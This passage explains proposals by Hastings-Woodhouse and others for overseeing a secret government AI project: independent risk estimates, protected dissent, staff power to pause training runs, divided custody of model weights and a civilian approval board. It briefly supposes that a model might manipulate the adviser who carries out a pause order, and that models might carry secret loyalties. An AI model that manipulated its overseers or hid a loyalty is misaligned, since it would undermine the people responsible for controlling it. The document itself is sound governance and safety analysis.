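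**Separate risk monitoring** means that one team estimates the danger and others decide what to do about it. In 1983 the US National Research Council warned that mixing the two tasks can distort the estimate. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the monitors estimate the probability of catastrophe before each major step, such as training a model or using it inside the project. Their estimates would be rough, because experts disagree enormously about these risks, but they could still be better than Qian Xuesen's estimate of six in 100,000, which covered a single town. The main obstacle is compartmentalisation, which in China at first kept even the size of the warhead from the missile's designers.

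**Protected dissent** could follow a process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a surrogate who speaks for the employee and keeps his name secret. She would also let any member of the technical staff briefly stop a training run, as any worker at Toyota can stop the production line. An adviser who had no contact with the model would carry out the order, so that the model could not manipulate him. Because a saboteur could misuse this power, longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

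Whistleblower law is a weak point. It protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove about a risk that nobody can measure. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Even so, an employee of a secret project who went to a newspaper could face prison.

**Divided custody** would work best against exclusive access, and it is compatible with secrecy. One agency could guard the weights, another could train the models, and neither could start a new use of a model alone. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before it trained a larger model or used one for certain kinds of research. The president could order a halt alone, but only the board could let the work resume. This is stricter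 than the rule for nuclear weapons, which the president can order used without anyone's agreement.

Much would depend on who could fire the board. She suggests appointing it like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. After the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, a president could perhaps dismiss such members whenever they said no. Her board would judge only whether a system was technically safe, not what the government did with it, and she leaves the danger of concentrated power out of her proposals. To address that danger, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want independent experts to check models for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the most powerful systems, so that no single office has abilities the others cannot match. An agency could grant that access to people with security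 clearances, but it would have to give up its monopoly on those systems.

**Planned succession** is not among Hastings-Woodhouse's seven features, although she wants a plan for responding to an internal power grab. A succession rule would have to specify who takes over the access keys, the pause authority and the monitors' reports when the head of the project dies, resigns or is arrested. The successors would also have to be briefed on the project beforehand, whereas Truman was not briefed on the Manhattan Project until he became president in 1945.
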